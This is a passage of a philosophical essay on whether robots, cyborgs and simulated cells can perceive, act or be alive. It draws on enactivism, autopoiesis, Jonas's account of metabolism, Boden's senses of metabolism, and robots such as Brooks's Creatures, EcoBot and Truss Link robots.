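# Whether robots and cyborgs can perceive, act and live

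## Robots, cyborgs and the embodied theories of mind

Embodied cognition is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science according to which the body, not just the brain or a program, helps make up or shape thinking and perceiving. These views spread from the mid-1980s, partly through philosophy and robotics laboratories, and they bear on how people describe machines. Engineers say that a robot sees an obstacle, decides to go round it and dies when its battery runs out. Many philosophers and roboticists treat such words as shorthand. Others think that the right kind of machine could literally see, decide and die, but they disagree about what kind that would be. A related question is whether a pacemaker or an artificial retina takes part in a person's own living and perceiving or remains a tool inside the body.

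### What robots and cyborgs are

In the usual engineering sense, a robot is a physical machine with sensors that register its surroundings, actuators such as wheels or grippers that act on them, and a controller that links the two. Corti, in *Robot as embodied agent?*, compares standard definitions and finds that they all describe a machine with a physical body that exists to do a job, either alone or with people. Palese (2012), in *Robots and cyborgs*, lists examples as varied as factory manipulators, lawnmowers, floor cleaners and underwater vehicles. A few writers also count pure software as a robot, but in the more common usage a chatbot is not one, because it has no body with which to move anything.

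The word "cyborg" is a contraction of "cybernetic organism". Clynes and Kline (1960) coined it in *Cyborgs and Space*, which proposed altering astronauts' bodily regulation to suit space instead of carrying an earthly environment there. They defined a cyborg as an organism with added parts that extend its self-regulation (the automatic steadying of such things as temperature and blood pressure) and work without its attention. Their example of a part already in use was a capsule that sits under the skin and slowly releases a drug, as little as 0.01 ml a day for 200 days. They published a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one inside it. They suggested adding a sensor to measure blood pressure, so that the difference between the reading and a reference value could control the dose. An astronaut who must keep adjusting equipment to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine", they argued, and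 automatic regulation was meant to leave astronauts free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

People now use "cyborg" more loosely. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyborgs* counts people with prosthetic limbs as elementary medical cyborgs, though an artificial leg does not regulate the body's chemistry. The wider sense covers devices that help a person stay alive (a drug pump), act (a prosthetic hand) or perceive (an artificial retina).

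Whether a robot perceives, whether it acts and whether it is alive are three separate questions, and their answers can differ. A person under deep anaesthesia is alive but neither perceives nor acts. A smoke detector responds to smoke, yet nobody concludes that it is alive. In a cyborg, the person is clearly alive and able to perceive, so the question is whether the device is part of that life and perception.

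### The thermostat that "wants" the room warm

Before asking whether robots and cyborgs can perceive, act and live, we have to settle what would count as an answer. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended saying that a thermostat "wants" the room warm or "thinks" the heating should come on. He credited a simple thermostat with only three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. For McCarthy, an ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The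 cause was a stuck valve. McCarthy granted that one can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he pressed the case partly to provoke.

As-if attribution means describing a system in mental or purposive words because they are useful, without holding that they are literally true of it. The philosopher John Searle made the contrast between literal and as-if attribution standard. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, discusses his division of intentionality (the directedness of a mind on something) into intrinsic, derived and "as if". A person's thirst is intrinsically about water. The written word "water" is about water only because writers and readers use it that way. For Searle, a thermostat merely behaves as if it were directed at something.

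In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) ask whose goal a machine is pursuing. The thermostat's "agenda" comes from its designer, so they judge talk of its concerns to be "purely metaphorical". They say the same of a robot whose designer gave it two extra inputs to encode hunger and thirst. The inputs help to steer the robot, but an observer supplied the labels, and Froese and Ziemke see no reason to think that the robot drinks in order to stop being thirsty. McCarthy would presumably have asked what further fact they thought was missing, since he held that mental ascription is perhaps never logically required even for humans. Both sides can therefore agree that the description works, but they disagree about whether wanting consists in anything beyond that.

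Functionalists hold that machines could have minds because they define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what brings it about and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. Any material that fills this role will do, whether neurons or silicon.

### Embodied cognition and the two strands of enactivism

Embodied theories arose largely in reaction to the view that the mind is software and the body is only hardware. Ziemke's *Are Robots Embodied?* reviews six claims that the psychologist Margaret Wilson had distinguished within embodied cognition. Three are that thought takes place in a situation, under time pressure, and for the sake of action. A fourth is that people use their surroundings to reduce mental work, as when players of the computer game Tetris move pieces on the screen to help them decide instead of working it out mentally. A fifth, held by a few theorists, is that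 the surroundings are part of the cognitive system. Only the sixth, that even abstract thought draws on bodily experience, gives the body a central role. An example is the way people speak of grasping an idea. Someone can therefore accept embodied cognition without having a view on which kinds of body could support a mind.

Enactivists hold the more definite thesis that a mind is an activity by which an agent brings about a meaningful world through its dealings with its surroundings. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch brought the term "enactive" into use in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They rejected both the idea that a mind recovers the features of a ready-made world and the idea that it projects a world of its own. Their main example was colour, which depends on the perceiver's nervous system and which other species have evolved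 to see differently, but which nobody simply makes up. Enactivism has since developed into two strands, which have very different implications for robots.

The sensorimotor strand goes back to Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who argued in 2001 that seeing is a way of exploring. On their account, to perceive is to use a practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, the lawful ways in which sensory input changes as one moves. Noë's book *Action in Perception* (2004) adopted the word "enactive" for this theory, and Froese and Ziemke complain that many researchers now associate the word only with it. The theory can encourage robot builders, because a camera on wheels also receives input that changes lawfully as it moves, and a controller can learn the laws.

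The biological strand begins with the organism. It grew out of Varela's work with Humberto Maturana in the 1970s, and Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo have since done much to develop it. A living thing keeps producing its own parts, a process Maturana and Varela called autopoiesis, or self-production. It ceases to exist if this process stops, so some encounters help it to continue and others threaten it. These enactivists hold that an organism evaluates encounters by these effects. They call this sense-making and take it to be the root of mind. Their account does not obviously apply to a camera on wheels. Froese and Ziemke regard the sensorimotor theory as largely compatible with the biological one but incomplete, because it presupposes an agent without explaining how one comes to exist.

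### Five kinds of embodiment

Ziemke sorts the literature's views on what kind of body a mind needs into five groups, from the most permissive to the most demanding.

The most permissive notion of embodiment is structural coupling, in which a system and its surroundings affect each other. Tom Quick and Kerstin Dautenhahn defined it precisely: a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can disturb the state of X, and some of X's possible states can disturb the state of E. Their example was a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which the wind disturbs and which in turn disturbs the flow of the wind. The definition is clear but nearly useless for studying minds, since practically everything satisfies it. A chatbot does, because the user's text changes its state and its reply changes what the user types next.

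Historical embodiment adds the requirement that a system's present state result from a long history of interaction with its surroundings. Alexander Riegler, whose definition Ziemke quotes, requires that a system have gained competence in the environment in which it developed. He allows that computer programs could qualify if they arose by self-organisation and not by explicit design. A present-day chatbot is a borderline case because nobody programmed its abilities by hand, but engineers chose the training material and set the standard of success.

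Physical embodiment requires a body in the ordinary sense, which excludes software agents but again includes the granite. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also required sensors and actuators that connect the system to the world. Ziemke does not treat this as a separate kind of embodiment, because it is hard to say exactly how a sensor differs from any other channel through which the world disturbs a thing.

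"Organismoid" embodiment requires a body that resembles an organism's in form or in its sensory and motor equipment. The resemblance can be slight. Henrik Lund, Barbara Webb and John Hallam mounted two microphones on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing helped select the right sound frequencies, which reduced the internal processing the robot needed, but its body was otherwise nothing like a cricket's. Cog was at the other extreme. Brooks's group built this humanoid robot because they argued that research on human-level cognition needs human-like machines. If people understand "grasping an idea" through the experience of grasping things, a robot without a hand could hardly understand the phrase.

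Only living bodies have organismic embodiment. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) provided part of the case for singling them out when he contrasted a watch with a newt. A watchmaker plans the watch, makes its hands, springs and cogs, and then assembles them. A newt, which Uexküll described as an acting plan, grows its organs outwards from a single cell and can repair damage by itself.

| Kind of embodiment | Chatbot | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | Animal |
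|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Historical | arguable | only if it learns or evolves | only if it learns or evolves | yes |
| Physical | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Organismoid | no | in single features at most | yes | yes |
| Organismic | no | no | no | yes |

Every organismic body is also organismoid and historical, every organismoid body is physical, and everything physical or historical is coupled to its surroundings. But a thing can have a body without the relevant history, like most robots, or perhaps the history without the body, like some programs. These kinds of embodiment are not ranked by intelligence, since a bacterium meets the most demanding condition and Cog does not. Ziemke concedes that this condition is in one way not very restrictive, because every living thing meets it, and he does not argue that human bodies make possible a different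 sort of cognition from other living bodies. He also limits his negative verdict on robots to the technology of his day.

### The animal's world and the lived body

Uexküll is better known for his idea of the *Umwelt*, the world as it has significance for a particular creature. The same oak is a perch to an owl and food to a beetle. Uexküll held that what a subject perceives makes up its perceptual world, what it does makes up its effector world, and the two form a closed unit. Roboticists have adopted the word, often to mean only that a robot's sensors and motors connect it to its surroundings. Froese and Ziemke object that Uexküll meant a world that matters to someone.

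Froese and Ziemke reconstruct the reasoning for believing that a newt has such a world in three steps. First, my own experience of a world in which I perceive and act gives me grounds to deny that I am only a mechanical structure. Second, I also experience other animals as agents in their own right, which gives me grounds to deny it of them. Third, it is then reasonable to suppose that what a scientist records as an animal's sensorimotor behaviour is, for the animal, a lived world. The second step is the vulnerable one, because people readily see purpose in machines too. Anyone who counts the impression of agency as evidence for newts has to explain why it does not count for robots. Uexküll's answer would have to rely on the difference between animals, which grow, and robots, which are assembled.

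The appeal to experience has roots in phenomenology, which studies experience as the person undergoing it lives it. Edmund Husserl, who founded the school, distinguished two ways in which a body can appear. *Körper* is the body as an object, which one can weigh, X-ray or operate on. *Leib* is the lived body, from which a person perceives and with which they reach for a cup. Both terms refer to the same body, which a person both has and is. In *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology*, Popova and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) trace how enactivists took the distinction from Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and they stress that the lived body is a centre of agency as well as of experience.

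Corti argues that robotics deals only with the *Körper*. Even the roboticists who gave the body a leading part in intelligence conceived of it as a mechanism. Pace Giannotta (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Science Fiction*, distinguishes weak from strong embodiment. The weak thesis holds that a mind depends on a body that functions in certain ways, and the strong thesis holds that the body must also feel. Pace Giannotta points out that when Brooks writes that a robot senses an object, he means a dependence of the form "if A, then B", which leaves open whether the contact feels like anything. Pace Giannotta also classifies O'Regan and Noë's theory as weak, which they could fairly dispute, since they offered it as an account of experience.

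The distinction between *Körper* and *Leib* matters in practice for cyborgs. Palese considers a pacemaker embodied because it takes part in the functions of the body and returns the heart to its natural rhythm. This reason concerns the *Körper* and leaves open whether a device can also become part of the *Leib*, so that a person perceives or acts with it rather than merely having it.

### Brooks's robots and a label withdrawn

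One group of robots shows how much the choice between the two strands of enactivism matters. In the late 1980s, mobile robots were usually built to construct an internal model of their surroundings, plan with it and then move. Brooks left out the model and built his "Creatures" in layers, each connecting sensing directly to action. The lowest layer made the robot move away from nearby objects and halt if something stood in its path. It might do this through two independent channels, one for starting to move and one for emergency stops, so there was no single point at which "perception" produced a representation of the world for the rest of the system. Further layers made the robot wander and then explore. Brooks's maxim was to use the world as its own model, and he hoped to build a fourteen-layer Creature with the intelligence of an insect within two years.

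Varela and colleagues were delighted by these machines, which had no internal representations and in which each layer picked out whatever was relevant to its own activity. They called the work a "fully enactive approach to AI" and one of the most promising lines of research at the time.

In a 2009 footnote, Froese and Ziemke remark that many researchers would probably no longer call the Creatures fully enactive, and they give two main reasons. The robots lack constitutive autonomy, which a system has when its processes depend on one another and together maintain its identity. They also lack adaptivity, the capacity to detect when they are drifting towards the limit of what they can survive and to counter that drift. This judgement reflects a change in the theory rather than in the robots, because Varela's earlier biology is largely missing from *The Embodied Mind* and became prominent only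 in later work.

The strain is already present in the 1991 text. Varela and colleagues count a system's actions as viable if they allow the system, or its lineage, to keep its integrity. A few pages later they call the Creatures viable in any world where someone switches them on and lets them loose. But a Creature switched off in a cupboard is still the same Creature. Its existence doesn't depend on anything it does, so Varela and colleagues have shifted, without saying so, to using "viable" in an as-if sense.

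About a decade before Froese and Ziemke wrote, Brooks himself observed that living systems remained far more robust and flexible than any robot, and wondered whether "we have all missed some organizing principle of biological systems". His worry was about performance, so better robots would resolve it, but even superb performance would not settle the enactivists' question of whether a robot's goals are its own.

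### From perceiving to being alive

Froese and Ziemke reach their diagnosis by starting from perception and asking what each stage presupposes. If O'Regan and Noë are right that perceiving is skilled exploration, then perception depends on action, and merely undergoing stimulation is not perceiving. Action in turn has to differ from accidental movement, and that difference seems to require an agent who intends something.

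The philosopher Hans Jonas denied that a feedback loop is enough for purpose. He discussed a torpedo that seeks its target. It senses and steers, and an onlooker can describe its whole course as aiming at a ship. Jonas argued that purpose also requires a centre of concern between the sensing and the moving, something for which hitting or missing makes a difference. He found this in organisms but not in torpedoes, and complexity was not the reason. A feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism has to keep going, "because to be going is its very existence". It can fail, so it has something at stake. Jonas located the source of the stakes in metabolism, the constant rebuilding of the body out of new matter, and hence in life.

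The last step of the argument is the weakest, as Froese and Ziemke admit. They say that it does not follow by logical necessity, that it should be judged by how coherent a theory it yields, and that metabolism may not be the only way to exist on such terms. A functionalist would reject an earlier step, by denying that concern is anything more than a causal role, which a machine could fill. If only living things have anything at stake, then a robot that is not alive neither acts nor perceives, however well it behaves, and we must first settle what makes something alive. But a robot might act and perceive without being alive if stakes can arise without life.

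## What it takes to be alive, and whether a machine could manage it

Biologists have no agreed definition of life. Beer, in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, sorts most scientific proposals into two kinds. The first lists the material ingredients of living things, namely particular molecules and their reactions. The second lists what living things typically do: use and store energy, keep their internal state steady, respond to stimuli, grow, replicate and evolve. The first kind rules out metal robots without explaining why the ingredients matter, and the second has trouble with living things that lack a listed activity, such as mules, which cannot reproduce. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, adds that if evolving were part of what "life" means, the basic living thing would be a population, and an individual lion or oak tree would no longer be a standard example.

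Enactivists define life by its organisation, meaning how the processes in a living thing depend on one another. They trace the idea to Immanuel Kant.

### Kant's tree and Jonas's metabolism

Kant called a living thing a natural purpose, by which he meant something that is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree, which keeps its species going by reproducing. It also produces itself as an individual by taking in matter and turning it into wood and leaves. Its parts preserve one another too; for example, the leaves feed the branches that carry them.

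Kant set two criteria for a natural purpose. Every part must exist for the sake of the other parts and of the whole, and the parts must form a whole by producing one another. A bicycle meets only the first criterion. The chain is there to turn the wheel, but it did not make the wheel and will not replace it when it wears out. The bicycle's purpose therefore lies with the people who make and ride it, whereas a tree's purpose seems to lie in the tree itself.

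Kant thought that we cannot understand how living things are organised without the idea of purpose. But he also thought this idea belongs to the observer's way of thinking, so science could not fully explain natural purposes. Froese and Ziemke reply that scientists can now describe how local processes give rise to a whole that in turn constrains them. This helps explain how parts could come to produce one another, but it doesn't by itself show that the whole has a purpose of its own rather than one an observer attributes to it.

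Jonas tried to close that gap with an argument from metabolism. Because an organism keeps rebuilding itself, it is not identical with any particular collection of atoms. But it needs the flow of new matter to continue, and it dies when the flow stops. Jonas called this combination "needful freedom". A robot has neither the freedom nor the need. It is just its present arrangement of matter and, like the torpedo, still exists after it stops working. Froese and Ziemke summarise the contrast by saying that an organism has its being "by doing".

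Dormant spores complicate this contrast. Some survive freezing for centuries, and it is unclear whether their metabolism stops or only slows to almost nothing. Boden would accept that a living thing's metabolism can stop completely, because we already speak of suspended animation and don't call a spore dead if it can still revive. Maturana and Varela would not, because for them an organism that stops producing itself has disintegrated as a unit. If some spores do stop completely and then revive, Jonas's claim is too strong, and a switched-off robot is less peculiar than he thought. The two would still differ in that a revived spore resumes rebuilding its own body, while a robot resumes moving a body that somebody else built.

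### Autopoiesis, worked through on a cell

Maturana and Varela turned these ideas into a definition in the early 1970s. Many enactivists use the later wording of Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce and destroy components, where the components

1. continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
2. make the system a distinguishable unit in the domain in which they exist.

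A bacterium meets both conditions. Sugar enters through its membrane, and enzymes inside break it down, using the energy and fragments to build more enzymes and fatty molecules. The fatty molecules replace those the membrane has lost, while the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on reacting. The enzymes and membrane thus regenerate the network that makes them (the first condition), and the membrane separates the bacterium from the surrounding water (the second). Neither lasts without the other, because if the membrane tears open, the enzymes drift apart and can't rebuild it, and if the enzymes are poisoned, the membrane decays.

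The definition excludes a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. It also excludes a set of chemicals in a test tube that speed up one another's production. Boden explains that Maturana and Varela don't count this network as autopoietic because the glass, not the network, sets its boundary. They also leave reproduction out of the definition, because a unit must exist before it can reproduce. They suggest that the first cells may have multiplied by accident, when an outside force broke a cell in two and each half kept enough of the network to carry on.

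By the late 1970s Varela was unhappy that people were applying autopoiesis to social institutions and other things that are not made of interacting molecules. He complained that they "confuse autopoiesis with autonomy", and he defined autonomy more broadly. A system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another for their own generation and together constitute the system as a unit, in whatever domain they exist. Varela's examples included the immune system and the nervous system. The broader definition is also useful for animals, because enactivists disagree about whether an animal is itself autopoietic or only a community of autopoietic cells.

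This is the constitutive autonomy that Froese and Ziemke found missing in Brooks's Creatures. Engineers mean something different when they call a robot autonomous. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, call the engineers' notion behavioural autonomy, meaning that the robot behaves independently of the experimenter in some relevant respect. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat has behavioural autonomy, but its navigation and its wheels do not produce each other.

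Enactivists usually also require precariousness, which means that the surrounding conditions tend to break the system up, and it lasts only because its own activity counteracts them. The stones of an arch hold one another in place, but the arch stands without doing anything, so it is not precarious in this sense. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, hold that instability of this kind is part of what autopoiesis means. Precariousness is different from fragility. A robot or a vase can shatter in a fall, but either will last for years on a shelf without doing anything. Some enactivists think that a self-sustaining habit could be precarious in the required sense without any metabolism.

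### How better and worse come in

A hungry animal is surely worse off than a well-fed one, although both are alive. So far the theory's standard of success is too crude to capture this difference. A system either is autopoietic or is not, so every event it survives is equally good for it. Froese and Ziemke argue that an event that destroys the system is not even bad for it afterwards, because nothing remains for the event to be bad for.

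Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed a remedy in 2005. He began with a system's viability set, the range of conditions it can survive, which may change over time. A system that stays within the boundary of this set because it can absorb some disturbance is merely robust. An adaptive system also distinguishes, when it is close enough to the boundary, between changes that carry it nearer and changes that carry it away, and it acts to slow or reverse those that carry it nearer so that it does not cross.

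Suppose that two simple cells each start with 100 units of stored energy and use 2 units an hour to rebuild themselves. Each falls apart if its store reaches zero. The first cell does nothing to stop the fall. The second responds when its store is down to 30 units and still falling. It swims in search of food for five hours, using an extra unit an hour, and then feeds, gaining 5 units an hour. A battery-powered robot starts with the same store and also uses 2 units an hour.

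| Hour | Cell that tolerates the fall | Cell that reverses the fall | Battery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 50 | 0, falls apart | 45 | 0, stops |
| 60 | gone | 75 | 100, after a person recharges it |

The first cell behaves the same way at hour 10 as at hour 49, although an observer can see that its position is getting worse. The second cell has 15 hours left when it starts to search (30 units at 2 an hour) and 5 hours left when it finds food (15 units at 3 an hour). If it also searches harder as the time left shrinks, its activity reflects how much danger it is in. For Di Paolo, this is what makes conditions better or worse for the cell itself.

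An engineer could easily program the robot to find a charger when its store reaches 30 units, and its column would then look like the second cell's. We therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a system has anything at stake. We also have to know what happens when the store reaches zero. The cell ceases to exist, whereas the robot still exists but is of no use until someone plugs it in.

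Paul Bourgine and John Stewart called a system cognitive if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint, and they allowed the constraint to come from outside the system. One of their examples was a robot that must keep moving on a table top without falling off. Froese and Ziemke object that we could then add any constraint we liked, such as that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot would stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though crossing made no difference to it. The objection is weaker against the rule about the table's edge, since a fall could destroy the robot. There Froese and Ziemke have to rely on the point that the robot does not produce itself.

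They conclude that sense-making, which means evaluating encounters by what they mean for one's own continuation, requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Varela's example is a bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sucrose. A chemist can describe, without mentioning food, how sucrose affects the membrane and how the flagellum pushes against the liquid. Sucrose is food only because the bacterium metabolises it to keep itself going. Varela therefore distinguishes the environment, which an observer can describe without reference to the organism, from the organism's world, which is close to Uexküll's *Umwelt*.

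Varela and Maturana called all living a process of cognition. Boden thinks this is confusing. She accepts that organisms are closely coupled with their surroundings, but sees no need to credit an oak tree with knowledge. Even if she is right about the word "cognition", sugar may still be good for a bacterium in a way that electricity is not good for a robot.

### The 1974 computer model

The first attempt to build an autopoietic system came soon after the definition. Varela (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, written with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, presented a computer simulation of a minimal case. Particles move at random on a two-dimensional grid. Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, sets out the chemistry as three rules, in which K is a catalyst, S is a substrate particle (the raw material) and L is a link:

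- K + 2S → K + L: the catalyst turns two substrate particles into a link.
- L → 2S: a link decays into two substrate particles.
- Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁: a loose link joins a chain of n links.

In the run that Battle illustrates, the catalyst makes a link at step 1, and the first bonds have formed by step 3. At step 8, a link that would help close the chain cannot bond with its neighbour, because the rules allow only obtuse angles. By step 16, the neighbour has decayed and the remaining links have joined into a closed boundary around the catalyst. Substrate passes easily through this boundary, links hardly pass at all, and the catalyst never does. So the catalyst keeps making links inside, and when part of the boundary decays, loose links can drift into the gap and repair it.

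The model elegantly illustrates how a boundary and the production inside it depend on each other, but it did not work quite as published. McMullin (1997) reviewed the algorithm to reimplement it and found significant discrepancies with the published results. McMullin and Varela (1997) then reported that the cell needs a further rule, "chain-based bond inhibition", to repair itself. The 1974 paper had not mentioned this rule, and they found it only by examining unpublished source code for an early version. The rule stops loose links near a chain from bonding with one another, which leaves them free to fill gaps. With this rule, boundaries do form and persist, so the basic result stands, though it takes more deliberate arrangement than the 1974 paper indicated.

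More fundamentally, the simulated cell may not satisfy the definition at all. In *Some Remarks on Autocatalysis and Autopoiesis*, McMullin later wrote that even his own reimplementation, built to exemplify autopoiesis, did not seem to be properly autopoietic. One obvious difficulty is that the cell cannot last without its catalyst, yet none of the three rules produces one, so the network does not regenerate everything it depends on.

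Battle looked for a measurable sign of life in a version where particles move and collide in continuous space. Over 30 minutes, the system held an average of 12.46 links with bonding switched on and 17.56 with it off, because without bonding no boundary kept substrate away from the catalyst. In a purely numerical version, the number of links inside the boundary settled at about 6.6 however much substrate there was at the start, and Battle interprets this stability as an internally set goal. But in that version substrate enters at a rate of 1/(L + 1), where L is the number of links, and decaying links carry it out at a rate of 0.02L. These rates are equal when L is about 6.6, and neither depends on the amount of substrate outside. The stability therefore follows from the entry rate Battle chose and is weak evidence that the cell has a goal of its own.

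### Is a simulated cell alive?

A perfect simulation of a cell would still leave open whether the simulated cell was alive. "Strong artificial life" is the thesis that something can be literally alive while existing only in a computer's virtual world. Christopher Langton, who organised the first conference on artificial life, wanted to separate the essence of life from any particular material. The biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a virtual world of self-copying programs that compete for computer memory. Shorter programs have an advantage because more of them fit. Some programs evolve that lack copying instructions and use those of others, as parasites do. Ray insisted that spreading such programs across a network of computers was an experiment in creating new forms of life.

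Langton and Ray have a reasonable case. Most of the usual properties of life, such as reproduction, adaptation and evolution, describe patterns rather than materials. The virtual creatures are also material, because they exist in physical machines that use energy, and they disappear if the machines lose power.

Boden's reply concerns metabolism, the one item on the list that is hard to treat as a pattern. She distinguishes three senses. In the weakest, to metabolise is just to depend on energy to exist, as Ray's programs do. In the second, an individual has its own supply of energy and uses it up in behaving. W. Grey Walter's wheeled "tortoises" of around 1950 did this, stopping from time to time to recharge their batteries. In the third, which is what biologists normally mean, an organism uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to behave. Neither Ray's programs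 nor the tortoises do that.

Boden argues that simulating the third kind of metabolism is not enough for life. She discusses *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose inhabitants, the norns, have 255 virtual chemicals whose reactions model digestion, poisoning and antibody production. Some players mourned when a norn died, but Boden says the norns are not alive because "there is no actual glucose, and no actual metabolism". She does not think life has to be carbon-based, and would accept a robot with some exotic biochemistry as alive if it really maintained itself.

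A functionalist may suspect that Boden has won by definition, since nothing virtual could meet her third sense. She anticipates a version of this complaint. She concedes that definitions change with science and that biologists may have good reason to add evolution to the list. But she sees no reason to drop metabolism unless one already accepts that life is an abstract pattern, which is the point in dispute. This seems to me close to a stand-off, although biologists' practice favours Boden.

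Varela agreed with her about simulations, writing that they can help us understand life but cannot reconstitute it. But his own broader definition, constitutive autonomy, makes this harder to defend, because it requires a system's processes to form a unit in whatever domain they exist. The simulated cell does hold itself together on its grid, and it disappears if its boundary stops repairing itself. Froese and Ziemke report that enactivists are divided over whether a computer model of an autonomous system could itself be autonomous.

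One objection is that someone can pause the program. The simulated cell stays in the computer's memory and later carries on exactly where it left off, much like Jonas's stopped machine. A defender could answer that time on the grid stops too, so nothing there decays during the pause. But this means that the simulated membrane falls apart only when the computer applies the decay rule, whereas a real membrane falls apart because of what it is made of.

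### Robots that digest and robots that grow

Physical robots avoid the problem of simulation, and two projects have given robots something like a metabolism. The first is the EcoBot series from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, where Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish, John Greenman and their colleagues powered robots with microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons that an electrode collects. The current is tiny, so EcoBot-II, from the mid-2000s, repeatedly stored charge until it had enough to move a few centimetres towards a light and send a temperature reading by radio. It could run for days on eight dead flies. EcoBot-III, from 2010, had 48 fuel cells and could also take in food and water and expel waste, though only in a prepared setting.

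EcoBot goes further than Grey Walter's tortoises because it gets its energy from real food. But bacteria digest the food, and they use it to maintain and multiply themselves, not to maintain the robot. People supplied the frame, motors, electrodes and circuits, and none of the food becomes part of these components. Humans also depend on gut bacteria, but human cells rebuild the gut. If EcoBot starves, the bacteria eventually die, and someone can clean out the fuel cells, add new bacteria and restart the same robot.

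The second project concerns the robot's body rather than its energy supply. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University published *Robot Metabolism*, which describes robots that grow by absorbing parts from their surroundings or from other robots. The robots are built from Truss Links, motorised bars that lengthen and shorten and have magnetic connectors at their ends. Separate bars crawled together into flat shapes, which then folded themselves into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedron that picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick went downhill more than 66 per cent faster. Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for what they call robot metabolism. A robot must grow without outside machinery, though other robots of the same kind may help, and it may receive nothing from outside except energy and robots or robot parts.

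These robots produce their own shape but not their parts. Each bar comes with its motors, battery, magnets and electronics already built in, whereas a cell takes in sugar and makes enzymes. The project therefore meets Kant's second criterion only in a weak sense, since one bar can pull another into place but cannot make or repair it. The magnets also keep holding the bars together after the robot stops.

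| System | What it produces | What comes from outside | If its activity stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | enzymes, membrane | nutrients | it normally decays |
| EcoBot | electricity, by means of its bacteria | body, bacteria, food | the robot remains |
| Truss Link robot | its arrangement of parts | finished parts, energy | the robot remains |

EcoBot could count as alive by Boden's second sense of metabolism, but neither robot does by her third sense or by Varela's definition. A machine that combined the two projects would still meet neither standard if it only used energy from digested flies to bolt together ready-made motors. It would have to make its motors, or whatever it used instead, and keep remaking them.

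### Building the conditions instead of the agent

Maturana and Varela accepted that people could in principle make a living system, and may even have done so already without realising it. They had a biochemical system in mind, and expected the scientist to set up conditions in which it would form itself.

Froese and Ziemke turn this thought into two design principles for enactive AI, their term for artificial systems that can both contribute to enactive theories of mind and draw on them. First, a system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description". Second, it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit of viability. Researchers can already study the second principle by itself, for example with artificial neurons that keep their own activity within bounds, as long as they remember that the experimenter chose those bounds.

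Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the "hard problem" of enactive AI. An engineer who designs a robot has already decided what the robot is, so the robot cannot have generated its own identity. Artificial evolution does not solve this, because the experimenter must still specify what counts as a candidate for the program to score and select. The designer would instead have to design surroundings that give rise to an agent, which in turn gives rise to behaviour. They expect success to bring a practical benefit. An ordinary machine that regulates its temperature can no longer do so if the regulator breaks, but a system that maintains its whole organisation would also maintain its regulators.

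The qualification "at some level of description" makes the principle easier to meet than it sounds. Froese and Ziemke include it because a system may look autonomous in one description and not in another. But if observers may choose the description, they need a way to show that the unit they have picked out really holds itself together. Otherwise, the principle will allow the as-if attributions it is supposed to exclude.

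To get round the problem, Froese and Di Paolo proposed that artificial evolution should improve an underlying medium until self-maintaining units were likely to form in it, instead of selecting agents. They concluded that their own model did not meet all the criteria for constitutive autonomy. A group of theorists in San Sebastián, led by Alvaro Moreno, doubts that any such model could produce the kind of agency that living things have. The group argues that robots and programs consist of inert building blocks, so the designer must always put in more complexity than comes out, whereas molecules react and combine by themselves. Froese and Di Paolo accept this as an argument about making actual organisms, but not as a reason to stop modelling them.

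Chemists have got closer to the first principle than roboticists have. Varela describes work by Pier Luigi Luisi's group on reverse micelles, tiny droplets of water enclosed by a layer of soap-like molecules. A reaction inside the droplet produces more of these molecules and so helps to make the droplet's own boundary. The chemists still supply the ingredients, but they do not assemble the boundary piece by piece. The makers of xenobots avoid this step by starting with living cells. Luisi, writing with Michel Bitbol, held that self-production of this minimal kind need not involve the active exchange with the surroundings that cognition requires. A droplet that makes its own boundary may do nothing when its supplies run low, like the first cell in the table of energy stores.

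## What separates an action from a movement

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook of artificial intelligence (1995) defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as wheels or arms. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, since it detects a chair leg and turns away. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, point out that a thermostat qualifies too, and they think such an inclusive concept is useless for theory. The definition also covers the float valve in a toilet cistern, since the float registers the water level and the valve shuts off the inflow when the level is high enough.

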